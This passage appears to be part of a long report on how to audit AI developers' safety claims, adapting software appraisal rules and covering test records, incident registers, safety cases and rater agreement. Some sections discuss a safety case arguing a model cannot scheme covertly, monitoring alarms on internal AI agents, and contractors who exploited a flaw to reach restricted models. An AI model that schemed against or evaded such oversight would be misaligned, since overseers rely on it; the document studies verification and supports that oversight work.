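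Under the SEI's 2006 requirements, the team then rates each goal. A goal is "satisfied" if the team judges that the organisation carries out the goal's practices, or acceptable alternatives, and that the weaknesses taken together do not significantly harm the goal. If the team lacks enough evidence, it records the goal as "not rated". Otherwise the goal is "unsatisfied". A process area passes only if all its goals are satisfied, and the organisation reaches a maturity level only if every applicable process area at that level and below has passed.

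The "not rated" category is worth copying. An organisation can't reach the level if a goal has too little evidence, but the team doesn't have to record a failure it hasn't found. Someone who scores AI developers from public documents constantly needs to distinguish missing evidence from evidence of failure.

### Three releases, one practice

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer says an outside organisation tests each new model for dangerous abilities before release. The developer has released three models this year, and a team applies the 2001 rules to all three.

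| Release | Direct artifact | Other evidence | Weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The tester's report, dated nine days before approval | Logs of the tester's access to the model; the tester confirms the dates in an interview | None | Fully |
| April | The tester's report, dated two days before approval | The head of safety explains in an interview how she used it | The tester had four days instead of the planned ten | Largely |
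| August | None | Calendar entries for two meetings with the tester; an engineer remembers the tester trying the model | Nobody can produce any results | Partially |

The company adds that the tester will write up the August results next month. This changes nothing, because it is a promise.

With one "partially" and no "not implemented", the team has to choose between "largely" and "partially" for the practice as a whole. If it scored the ratings 3, 2 and 1 and averaged them, it would get 2, or "largely", regardless of which release had the missing report. Under the SEI's rules, the team should consider why the ratings differ and how serious the weaknesses are. If August's model was the most capable of the three, "partially" is the better answer. The team would have to write at least one finding to explain it, and a goal that depended mainly on outside testing would be unsatisfied. If August's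 release was a minor update of April's model, the team could defend "largely" and might pass the goal.

If the company had no evidence for August, that release would be rated "not implemented", but the team could still rate the practice "largely implemented" overall. This leniency makes some sense for project planning, where one badly planned project costs money, but much less for tests meant to prevent a catastrophe, since the one untested model may be the dangerous one. A scorer who borrows the SEI's rules should change this one so that a practice can't be rated "largely implemented" if any release has no evidence of testing.

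### Why only Class A may produce a rating

Because full appraisals are expensive and not every organisation needs one, the SEI defined three classes of appraisal method. The table combines the SEI's 2006 requirements with the *Handbook for Conducting Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI)* by Hayes, Miluk and colleagues (2005), which covers the two lighter classes.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
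|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the practice established across the organisation? | Do projects use it? | Is the approach sound? |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews | Documents and interviews | Documents or interviews |
| Corroboration | Required | Required | Optional |
| Coverage of the whole organisation | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Smallest team | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Ratings of goals or levels | Yes | No | No |

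One qualified person can finish a narrow Class C appraisal in a day. A Class B appraisal used as a practice run for Class A often takes four to eight people five to eight days. A full Class A appraisal takes about three months, including preparation.

A rating describes the whole organisation, and people use it to compare organisations. Only a Class A appraisal requires enough evidence to support one. Its team needs corroborated evidence for every practice, from a representative sample, and must give interviewees a chance to correct the findings. A Class B team may have looked at two unrepresentative projects, and a Class C team may have looked only at plans. Hayes and colleagues point out that poor implementation can make a good approach useless. Class B and C teams can still report strengths and weaknesses and mark individual practices red, yellow or green.

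By this standard, SaferAI's reading of twelve safety frameworks resembles a Class C appraisal, because Stelling and colleagues used one kind of evidence, and it concerned the developers' approach. Under the SEI's rules, they could have marked each criterion red, yellow or green but could not have given any company an overall score. Applying that limit to AI now would be too strict, since a ban on scoring companies without inside access would leave the public with almost no ratings. But anyone who publishes a score based on documents alone should say so next to the number.

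### What ISO/IEC 33002 requires

The international standard for process assessment, ISO/IEC 33002 (*Information technology — Process assessment — Requirements for performing process assessment*, 2015), is less prescriptive than SCAMPI. Its general rules for collecting data accept "direct or indirect evidence" and do not require a fixed combination of artifacts and affirmations. Assessors write down their own method, which must meet certain conditions.

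Assessors must have objective evidence for each process they assess. The evidence must be representative of how the organisation carries out that process, and the data as a whole must be consistent. Assessors must also keep a trail from each rating to the evidence behind it, which lets a critic with access to the record dispute a rating by asking which document or interview supports it.

The standard has three classes of assessment, each representing a different level of confidence in the result. The class determines how much evidence assessors need, how well it must represent the organisation, and how thoroughly it must cover the individual elements of the assessment model. Assessors choose the class when they plan the work and state it in their report, along with the dates, the scope and, where it applies, how independent they are of the organisation. Readers can then distinguish a brief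 assessment from a thorough one that gave the same rating.

### Whether a higher rating predicts better results

All these rules concern whether an organisation follows its practices. Buyers cared about ratings because they expected better software from firms that did.

The favourable evidence includes a survey in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* by Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996). The researchers questioned 138 people from 56 organisations in the United States and Canada, one to three years after a CMM appraisal. They sought someone in charge of process improvement, a project manager and a respected developer from each organisation. The response rate was 83%.

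Among respondents at level 3, 80% described their organisation's ability to meet schedules as good or excellent, compared with 39% at level 1. The figures for staff morale were 60% and about 23%. Everyone at level 3 called their products good or excellent, while almost a quarter of those at level 1 called theirs fair or poor. Differences between levels were statistically significant on five of six measures and nearly so on the sixth, meeting budgets. Reported customer satisfaction, however, dipped at level 2.

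These differences are large, but they rest on the opinions of respondents, who supplied both their organisation's level and its performance. People who have spent years improving a process may want to believe it worked, though developers answered much as the process managers did, which eases this concern. The significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because colleagues from the same firm don't give independent answers. Better-run firms may also find it easier both to reach higher levels and to finish on time, in which case the process explains less of the difference. Case studies are even weaker evidence. Goldenson and colleagues note that firms rarely publicise failed improvement efforts, and that only fairly mature firms collect the data to show an improvement.

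Koch reports contrary evidence from a 2004 survey of 89 applications by the inspection company Reasoning, in which firms that claimed a CMM level did better only at repairing their code. This survey measured results better, because Reasoning examined the code with automated tools instead of asking people how good it was.

The survey's weak point is that it sorted firms by the levels they claimed. The same article describes a supplier that advertised level 4 but had never been appraised, and false claims would blur any real difference between the levels. Koch gives no defect rates or count of firms at each level. The article also gives no sign that Reasoning allowed for differences in the size or difficulty of the applications, so a level 5 firm with harder work could easily look worse.

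The two surveys measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Respondents to one answered questions mainly about schedules, budgets and morale at levels 1 to 3, while the other was a count of defects in code from firms claiming levels up to 5. Together they are modest evidence that firms with better ratings are better at keeping to plans and fixing known faults, but no good evidence that their code has fewer faults to begin with. Jay Douglass, a director at the SEI, said that a higher level significantly reduced a buyer's risk, but he also told Koch, "You can be a Level 5 organization that produces software that might be garbage."

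If the same holds for AI, a verified safety process would be better evidence of how a developer will handle a danger it has found than of whether its model is dangerous. Nobody can yet test this the way Reasoning tested code, because the worst harms are too rare for a meaningful count.

### What gets past the rules

Good rules of evidence make false claims hard to support. To fake the outside testing of a single model, a company would need a false report, backdated emails and access logs to match, and several employees willing to tell the same story to interviewers who choose the questions. If it didn't know which releases the appraisal team would pick, it would need all of this for every release. A determined company could still do it, but most would find it easier to run the tests.

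It is much easier to leave evidence out, because the organisation assembles it and the appraisers mostly see what the organisation has chosen to collect. Suppose that a developer commissions two outside tests, dislikes the first report and submits only the second. The second report is genuine, the tester will confirm it, and the appraisers rate the practice "fully implemented". To catch the omission, they would have to ask for a list of every test the developer commissioned and talk to people the developer had not put forward.

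Outsiders are less able to judge a rating than the appraisal team, because they usually see only the result. The record linking the rating to its evidence goes to the executive who commissioned the appraisal, and the company controls how much of the detail it shares further. One appraiser told Koch that firms often asked for the detailed findings as shallow slide presentations, which she called "fluffernutters". A reader who sees only "level 5" can't tell whether the team reached it by choosing "largely" over "partially" a dozen times. The rating can also stay valid for three years, so some of the projects behind it may have ended long ago.

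## Documents that can show a safety practice took place

CMMI appraisers work from a published list of practices, so they know roughly which documents each practice should produce. AI safety has no agreed list of this kind, and a scorer who reads only what a developer hands over will rarely notice what is missing. Before requesting any documents, the scorer can make gaps easier to spot by listing the records each practice would have produced.

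*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence inside an AI company by whether it concerns the company's formal structure (organisation charts, board minutes), procedures (approval emails, request tickets), daily operations (message threads, watching someone carry out a task) or technology (test results, system logs). Formal documents are the easiest and safest to share, but a reviewer who sees nothing else can't tell whether staff still follow the rules. The table below lists the records to expect from seven common safety practices.

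| Practice | Records it leaves | What they can prove | What they can't prove | Who could inspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing | Test logs and configurations, a threshold document older than the tests, contracts with outside evaluators | Which model staff tested, when, how and with what result | That the tests were hard enough, or that there were no others | Outside evaluators, a government AI institute |
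| Decision to release | Checklist, sign-offs, the safety group's recommendation, exception records | Who approved the release, when, and which results existed by then | That the approver read the results or felt free to refuse | The board, an auditor |
| Safeguards | Filter settings, filter logs, reports of attempts to break the filters | That the safeguard ran on the traffic in the logs | That it ran on all traffic, or would stop a skilled attacker | An auditor working on the company's premises |
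| Security of model weights | Access lists, access logs, penetration-test reports, certificates | Who could reach the weights, and who did so by a monitored route | That nobody copied them by another route | A security audit firm |
| Internal deployment | List of internal models with dates of first use, compute records, escalation logs | When staff began using a model, and whether anyone followed up alarms about it | That the list is complete, unless the compute records add up | Evaluators with employee-like access |
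| Incident handling | Incident register, timelines, records of repairs | How quickly the company dealt with incidents it noticed | How many it missed or never wrote down | An auditor, a regulator |
| Whistleblowing | Policy, case statistics, case files | That staff use the channel and somebody responds | That staff who kept quiet had nothing to report | A board committee or outside law firm; anyone, for the totals |

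### Testing and the decision to release

Testing software writes a test log as it runs, recording each question, the model's answer, the score and the time. The accompanying configuration file specifies the exact version of the model, the tools it could use, how many attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on. The log can mislead without the configuration. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn about developers who publish results only for models with safeguards in place. Those models look less dangerous than they would if someone found a way around the safeguards. An assessor who has both files can add up the scores, compare the total with the published figure and rerun a few questions on the same version.

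The assessor also needs a document in which staff recorded, before the first test, which result would count as dangerous. If they set the threshold after seeing the score, they can make almost any model pass.

If outsiders took part, there should be a contract. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The contract shows when the evaluators' access began, what they could do with the model and whether the developer could stop them publishing. The evaluators have their own copy, so the developer can't quietly change it. A scorer with no access to the company can still write to the evaluators to ask whether they did the work and how long they had. Homewood and colleagues rate such inquiries as low in confidentiality.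 The evaluators may have agreed not to answer, which is also worth recording.

A fully ticked release checklist proves little, because someone can fill it in within two minutes. It becomes useful when each sign-off has a name, a time and a link to the reports behind it, since the assessor can then check whether those reports existed at that time. The person signing must also have had the power to refuse. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives, and it urged OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. At either company, the most informative file would be one on a release that the safety staff objected to.

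Exception records list each time someone skipped or postponed a required step, why, and who allowed it. A developer that enforces its rules will usually have a few, because schedules slip and outside testers are sometimes unavailable. If there are none, the assessor should pick the year's most hurried release and look for evidence that every required step took place.

### Safeguards, security and internal use

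A safeguard can be missing without its own logs showing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

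An assessor who read the filter logs during those eleven months would have found nothing wrong, because the logs did not include the unfiltered exchanges. To find the gap, the assessor would have had to compare the number of logged exchanges with a separate count of all the exchanges the models handled. Checking any claim that a safeguard covers "all" traffic requires that comparison.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message the contractors had sent, and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate attempts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that the gap did no harm, but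 its strength depends on how many harmful conversations the screening missed. Reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude did not flag would help to estimate that number.

Evidence of security comes from more ordinary records. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An assessor can compare the list of people with access to the weights against the current staff list to find any who have left or changed jobs. Certificates also help. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic holds one for the information security standard ISO 27001, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Technology companies often advertise such certificates but show the audit report only to people who sign a nondisclosure agreement, so a scorer should at least ask which systems the auditors examined. Even logs that appear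 complete can't rule out theft, because a skilled thief would avoid being logged or alter the logs.

Developers can most easily leave out of their disclosures the models that only their own staff use. In the same August disclosure, Anthropic mentioned a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5, which it had no plans to release and had not put through its full set of pre-deployment tests. A scorer who asked only about released models would have missed it. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. An assessor could check whether any developer does this by comparing the date staff first used a model with the dates of its tests.

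Compute records can show whether the list of internal models is complete. Training a large model takes a lot of computing, and the developer's data centres log who used it. Suppose a developer's declared projects account for 80% of the logged computing time. Customers may have used some of the rest, but the developer should be able to explain all of it. A large unexplained remainder could come from training an undeclared model. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They consider it technically hard and expect auditors with limited access to take the company's figures on trust.

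Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally, and Charnock and colleagues want assessors to check whether staff review the resulting alarms and escalate the serious ones. An escalation log should show who looked at each alarm, when, and what they did. A log in which one person closed three hundred alarms in ten minutes would show that the monitoring is running but that staff aren't reading the alarms.

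### Incidents and complaints

Anthropic learned of a second failure on its contractor platforms in April 2026, when an outsider warned that contractors might be misusing its models. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. An assessor could check the 90 minutes against two timestamps in an incident register, one for the tip and one for when the key stopped working, and whoever sent the tip could confirm the first. A scorer should rate detection and response separately, because Anthropic was slow to detect the problem but quick to respond.

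An assessor can test whether an incident register is complete by checking it for incidents that outsiders already know about from tips, news reports and customer complaints. If the register contains only six of ten such incidents, it probably also lacks a substantial share of the incidents that outsiders don't know about.

Whistleblowing is harder to check because the case files have to stay private. *AI Companies*, a comparison by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), covers OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. None of the six had published data on what happened to the reports they received. Campaigners call such data "Level 2 transparency". Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes it as statistics on how often staff use the internal channels and how the company resolves each alert. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and Anthropic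 published one later, but the other four had not done so when AIWI compared them.

A policy on raising concerns can show what staff may report, but not whether anyone has reported anything. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, for example, covers intentional violations of the company's AI safety policies and invites staff to raise other concerns. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but thought that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and otherwise suppressing dissent.

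The most useful figures would be the number of safety reports each year, the share that investigators upheld, how long the cases took, and how many of the people who reported still work at the company a year later. A high number of reports is not a bad sign. If a company with thousands of employees receives none, the most likely explanation is that staff don't know about the channel or don't trust it. Where the numbers are very small, the company can publish ranges so that nobody can work out who reported.

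### What system cards and safety cases add

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors compare the dated, public test results in a system card with the private logs to detect selective disclosure. But *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects published test results and measures how completely developers report them, points out that a complete report may still describe a superficial test. Some of the relevant information exists only in process records.

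A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), leading developers now give such arguments a prominent place in their safety policies. A system card may report that a model failed a test of its ability to deceive. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why failing that test means the model can't do serious harm, which gives critics an explanation to challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has some of this structure. Its section on sabotage is a series of numbered claims, starting with expectations based on experience with earlier models and on the incentives in training.

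Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini fell short, so the company concluded that it couldn't cause severe harm in this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after working on the case about one day a week for three months.

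The reviewers thought the argument was unusually explicit for the industry, which allowed them to find a weak step. Google DeepMind assumed that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. As a counterexample, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and involved no stealth.

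The reviewers did not have the engineering documents that would normally support a safety case, such as a hazard analysis. They also could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. The second gap is more serious for a scorer, because a safety case written after a release had no effect on the decision, even though it shows that somebody thought about the risk. A sign-off that refers to a particular version of the safety case would show that it was used in the decision.

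Both kinds of document are still the developer's own account. Their writers usually want the model to be safe and may want it released, and the reviewers warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken the argument. A scorer can still use the documents to find evidence, since every figure and claim about a test should be traceable to a log or dated file that an assessor can request.

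### STREAM and the reports it measures

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, specifies what a developer should disclose about a test. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) on chemical and biological risks.

| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
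|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out; a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions; how graders scored the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version; active safeguards; how testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Performance | Average or best scores; uncertainty; the number of runs |
| Baseline | How human experts did, or another useful comparison |
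| Interpretation | What would have overturned the conclusion; how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment; notable disagreements |

A report earns partial credit on a criterion if it includes the minimum details, and full credit if it also includes most or all of the rest. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement.

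Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. For any one test, the report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at least partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on its o3 model met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Counting the best report on each criterion, the three together fully met 8 of 23 criteria, partly met 8 and missed 7. None of them included a sample question, fully explained how testers drew out the model's abilities, or gave concrete conditions under which the developer would have changed its conclusion.

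Some omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, and Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the others.

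Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports, so the industry average was probably lower. But the developers wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and all three researchers had helped create the standard they were applying. The models are also well out of date now. The results are better evidence of what developers tend to leave out than of how any company reports today.

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues state that it doesn't measure how good the tests are. A developer could in principle get full marks with invented figures. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators also report the background to their work and the reasons for their choices. This would help readers judge the test, but they would still have to take the information on trust.

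### How documents mislead

Records that staff write just before the reviewers arrive often have creation dates close together, the same wording throughout and no earlier drafts or comments. A document dated January may mention a team that the company did not set up until May. The file history in the company's software is usually harder to fake than a date typed on the first page, so an assessor should ask to see the file in the system where the company keeps it instead of accepting a copy.

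A company can also present somebody else's paperwork. The CMMI Institute's *Data Sufficiency* describes several cases in which lead appraisers received documents that did not belong to the organisation they were appraising. The institute treats such documents as inadmissible and requires appraisers to trace every artifact and affirmation to the projects and support functions of the unit they are rating. If evidence contradicts the sponsor's description of the unit, appraisers should find out why, which may lead to the appraisal being cancelled. An appraiser who finds fraud should report it to the institute. If the institute decides that someone knowingly accepted fraudulent information to help a company get its rating, it rejects the appraisal and can withdraw the lead appraiser's certification.

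The rule about tracing evidence would be useful in AI, where several developers belong to much larger groups. For example, a security certificate for the parent company's cloud business doesn't show who can copy the AI team's models. The penalties would be harder to apply in AI, because assessors don't yet have licences that could be revoked.

Coached witnesses tend to use the same phrases and to describe the procedure fluently without being able to describe the last time they followed it. A good test is to ask someone to open the most recent ticket and explain it. Another defence is to name interviewees just before each session, as an appraiser did in Koch's example. Uncoached staff may also hold back. Homewood and colleagues mention that employees may fear retaliation, want to protect their pay, or worry about breaching confidentiality agreements. Employees who know that reviewers will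 read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record.

Legal agreements can also keep staff silent. According to The Information, until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. An assessor should ask what current and former staff have signed before drawing conclusions from their silence.

Genuine records can mislead too, if the company chooses which ones to show. Signs of this include a sample made up entirely of well-planned releases and a set of records that never contains a failure. If a serious release check finds a problem one time in ten, the chance that 40 checks in a row find nothing is about 1.5%, so a clean record over 40 checks suggests that the checks are too easy or that someone has removed the failures. Over five checks the chance is 59%, so five clean releases are not suspicious.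 Because AI developers release few major models, an assessor will learn more from frequent events, such as individual test runs and monitoring alarms.

### Dates, samples and one decision from end to end

A developer can show that a document existed by a certain date without publishing the document itself. It can instead publish a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. If the developer publishes the hash of its threshold document in January and shows the document to an assessor in June, the assessor can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has edited the text since January. This doesn't prove that the document is true or that it was the only one, because a dishonest developer could publish hashes of a strict version and a lenient version and later reveal whichever suited it. The developer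 should therefore register one document for each model and say what it is for.

The assessor should also pick the sample by getting a full list of releases, exceptions or alarms, comparing it with other sources such as public announcements, and then drawing from it at random. Homewood and colleagues suggest something similar for controls, the specific checks that a company can break its commitments into, with a reviewer testing a random set of them. In their example, a developer that promises to keep a safety case accurate after release might name two people to monitor it and hold a meeting after each release.

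An assessor can instead follow one decision from start to finish. To check the hypothetical claim above, that Organisation Y tested the release version of Model M before the head of safety approved it, an assessor might collect these records.

| Record | Date | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold document | 12 January | Anyone who saved the published hash |
| Contract with Y | 9 February | Y |
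| Test logs, for version 7 of Model M | 2–13 March | Y |
| Y's report | 16 March | Y |
| Approval by the head of safety | 20 March | Colleagues who received the email |
| Deployment log, for version 9 of Model M | 24 March | Nobody outside the company, except for the date |

Y tested version 7 and the company released version 9, so the claim that Y tested the release version is false, even though every document is genuine and all the dates are in the right order. If the change was trivial, there should be a record of somebody deciding that it did not need a new test. A reader of the system card could not discover the problem, and an assessor who checked each document separately could easily miss it.

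Tracing one decision takes time and shows only how the company handled that decision. It complements a random sample well, since the sample covers more cases in less depth. An assessor with time to trace only one decision should choose the release with the most capable model or the tightest schedule.

### Records that have to stay secret

Developers object that they can't open these files to outsiders, and they are right about some of them. Test questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and details of security systems could help a thief. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

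Confidentiality justifies withholding less than developers sometimes suggest. Homewood and colleagues rate organisation charts, process documents, internal reports and signed management statements as low in confidentiality, board minutes and approval emails as medium, and system logs, test results and operational messages as high. Even with the most sensitive files, usually only the contents are secret, so a developer can normally disclose that a test took place on a certain date, who ran it, which version they used and how many exceptions managers granted that year.

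Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting the documents' confidential contents with methods from other industries. Companies planning a merger, for example, let a small team read confidential files in a "clean room", an isolated space or computer system, and keep that team away from commercial decisions. An AI developer could have assessors work under a nondisclosure agreement, on its premises or on computers it controls, and split the work so that no single assessor sees everything. Homewood and colleagues add that the developer can log every file the assessors open. Some software is also designed to let evaluators test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this approach, but only on small systems that were not in real use.

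The public then needs a version it can read. METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, using drafts with and without redactions and further evidence the company gave in writing and in conversation. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Readers could not see what Anthropic had removed, but they had the opinion of a reviewer who had seen it. Charnock and colleagues propose stricter rules for reports written by outside evaluators. The developer could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

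A reader should check exactly what the reviewer examined. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a later Anthropic report, that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR saw some of this material through other work but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Developers can also redact too much. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and excessive redactions in the August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the model's review criticized Anthropic for entirely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, instead of publishing a more abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A developer's own model is not an independent reviewer,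 but a human assessor can use its criticism to request a specific file.

A company may announce only that a review took place. Nuclear power plants do this with their industry association's peer reviews, whose findings stay confidential. Homewood and colleagues think such an announcement gives outsiders very little assurance. A useful summary would at least include which records the reviewers asked for and which they saw, who chose the sample, how many exceptions they found, and what kinds of information the company removed.

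If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. A scorer should first check that the company had a workable way to comply. Refusing to email system logs to a stranger means little, but refusing to let a vetted assessor read them on the company's own computer is a reason to lower the score. If the company has a good reason, the scorer should record the practice as "not rated", because a good reason for secrecy doesn't show that the practice took place.

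## How far self-ratings exceed independent ratings

When a scorer asks for records and gets only the developer's own rating of its practices, the scorer needs some basis for deciding how far to mark that rating down. The best basis is a set of cases in which an organisation and an outsider separately rated the same practice. Researchers collected such pairs for software processes in the 1990s, in friendly conditions, and found insiders only slightly more generous than outsiders overall. US defence contractors score their own cybersecurity with contracts at stake, and a few have been wrong by most of the scale.

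### Bias, scatter and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a company rates 20 of its practices as adequate or inadequate, an outside assessor does the same, and they disagree about six. If the company gave the higher rating in nearly all six cases, its ratings are biased upwards and a discount would help. If each gave the higher rating about half the time, the disagreement is scatter, so at least one of them isn't applying the standard consistently. A discount wouldn't reduce scatter, but more evidence or another assessor might.

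Many published figures on the reliability of assessments measure only random variation in scores. El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, give the usual formula, X = T + E, where X is the score an organisation receives, T is its "true" score and E is random error. They define T as the average score the organisation would get if people assessed it repeatedly. So if every assessor is too generous by the same amount, that generosity becomes part of T.

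Self-ratings can be inflated and still score well on statistical reliability. When Bollinger and McGowan attacked the statistical reliability of the 1987 questionnaire, Humphrey and his colleague Curtis replied that its questions for levels 2 and 3 had scored 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1. Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*, also found it highly reliable in this sense. But alpha depends on whether the answers to different questions rise and fall together, so it would stay much the same if every firm exaggerated all its answers to the same degree. Jung and Goldenson (2002), in *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model*, found values above 0.9 in 676 CMM assessments and acknowledge in a footnote that systematic error does not affect reliability.

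To compare two raters, researchers mostly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of ratings on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out their same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The ratings in the example of the 20 practices might look like this.

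| | Outsider: adequate | Outsider: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: adequate | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Company: inadequate | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 14 of the 20, so p_o is 0.70. By chance, both would say "adequate" 15/20 × 11/20 = 41.25% of the time and "inadequate" 5/20 × 9/20 = 11.25% of the time, so p_e is 0.525. Kappa is therefore 0.175 ÷ 0.475, or 0.37. On the most common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", those up to 0.60 as "moderate" and those up to 0.80 as "substantial". The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed these labels and acknowledged that they were arbitrary.

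The company gave the more generous rating in five of the six disagreements. If the six had split three and three, kappa would have been almost the same, at 0.34, but the bias would have disappeared. Kappa alone therefore can't show inflation, and one also has to count the disagreements in each direction. Five out of six is still weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed six times comes up heads at least five times about 11% of the time. Fifteen out of twenty would be much more convincing, because a fair coin would come up heads at least that often only about 2% of the time.

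### Insiders and outsiders at an aircraft company

*Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, by El Emam, Briand and Smith, reports a 1996 trial from the international SPICE project. It took place at a UK aircraft manufacturer with 5,000 employees, where about 50 people worked on software for the rigs on which engineers test an aircraft's electronics before fitting them. The assessors examined 15 processes, such as peer review and quality assurance. They rated three processes in three projects each and the other twelve once, for a total of 21 process instances.

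One of five employees and one of three outsiders rated each instance. They sat in the same interview and shared the questions, but took their own notes and made their ratings before discussing them. The employees had taken a five-day course the week before, and none rated a project they had worked on. Each assessor graded between 13 and 21 practices per instance as fully, largely, partially or not adequate.

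The pairs agreed perfectly on four processes. The researchers wanted enough data to be fairly sure that kappa was above 0.4. Nine processes met this benchmark and six missed it.

| Process that missed the benchmark | Identical ratings | Kappa | Who tended to rate lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining systems and software | 16% | −0.13 | The insider |
| Quality assurance | 52% | 0.28 | The outsider |
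| Implementing the software design | 57% | 0.33 | Neither |
| Defining the standard process | 50% | 0.37 | The outsider |
| Peer reviews | 74% | 0.50 | Neither |
| Integrating and testing software | 94% | 0.65 | Not tested |

Integration and testing missed the benchmark only because the assessors gave nearly all its practices the same grade, which made it hard to tell real agreement from chance. For software design and peer reviews, the assessors' grades differed with no consistent pattern. El Emam and colleagues suggest that the definitions of these processes may be too vague, that the four grades may be confusing, or that the assessors may not have collected enough evidence.

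That leaves three processes with a systematic difference, and an insider gave the higher ratings in only two of them. The same outsider rated both, so the difference could come from one strict assessor. On quality assurance, the insider defended his higher ratings by saying that he knew things the interviewees hadn't all mentioned. El Emam and colleagues take this as a sign of bias towards his employer, which seems a little hasty. The outsider followed the rule that assessors should rate the evidence they have both heard, but the insider's ratings may still have been closer to the truth.

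The insider who rated maintenance, the company's Chief Systems Designer, gave much lower ratings than the outsider did. El Emam and colleagues don't explain why. He may have known about problems that nobody raised in the interview, or he may have expected more of his own department.

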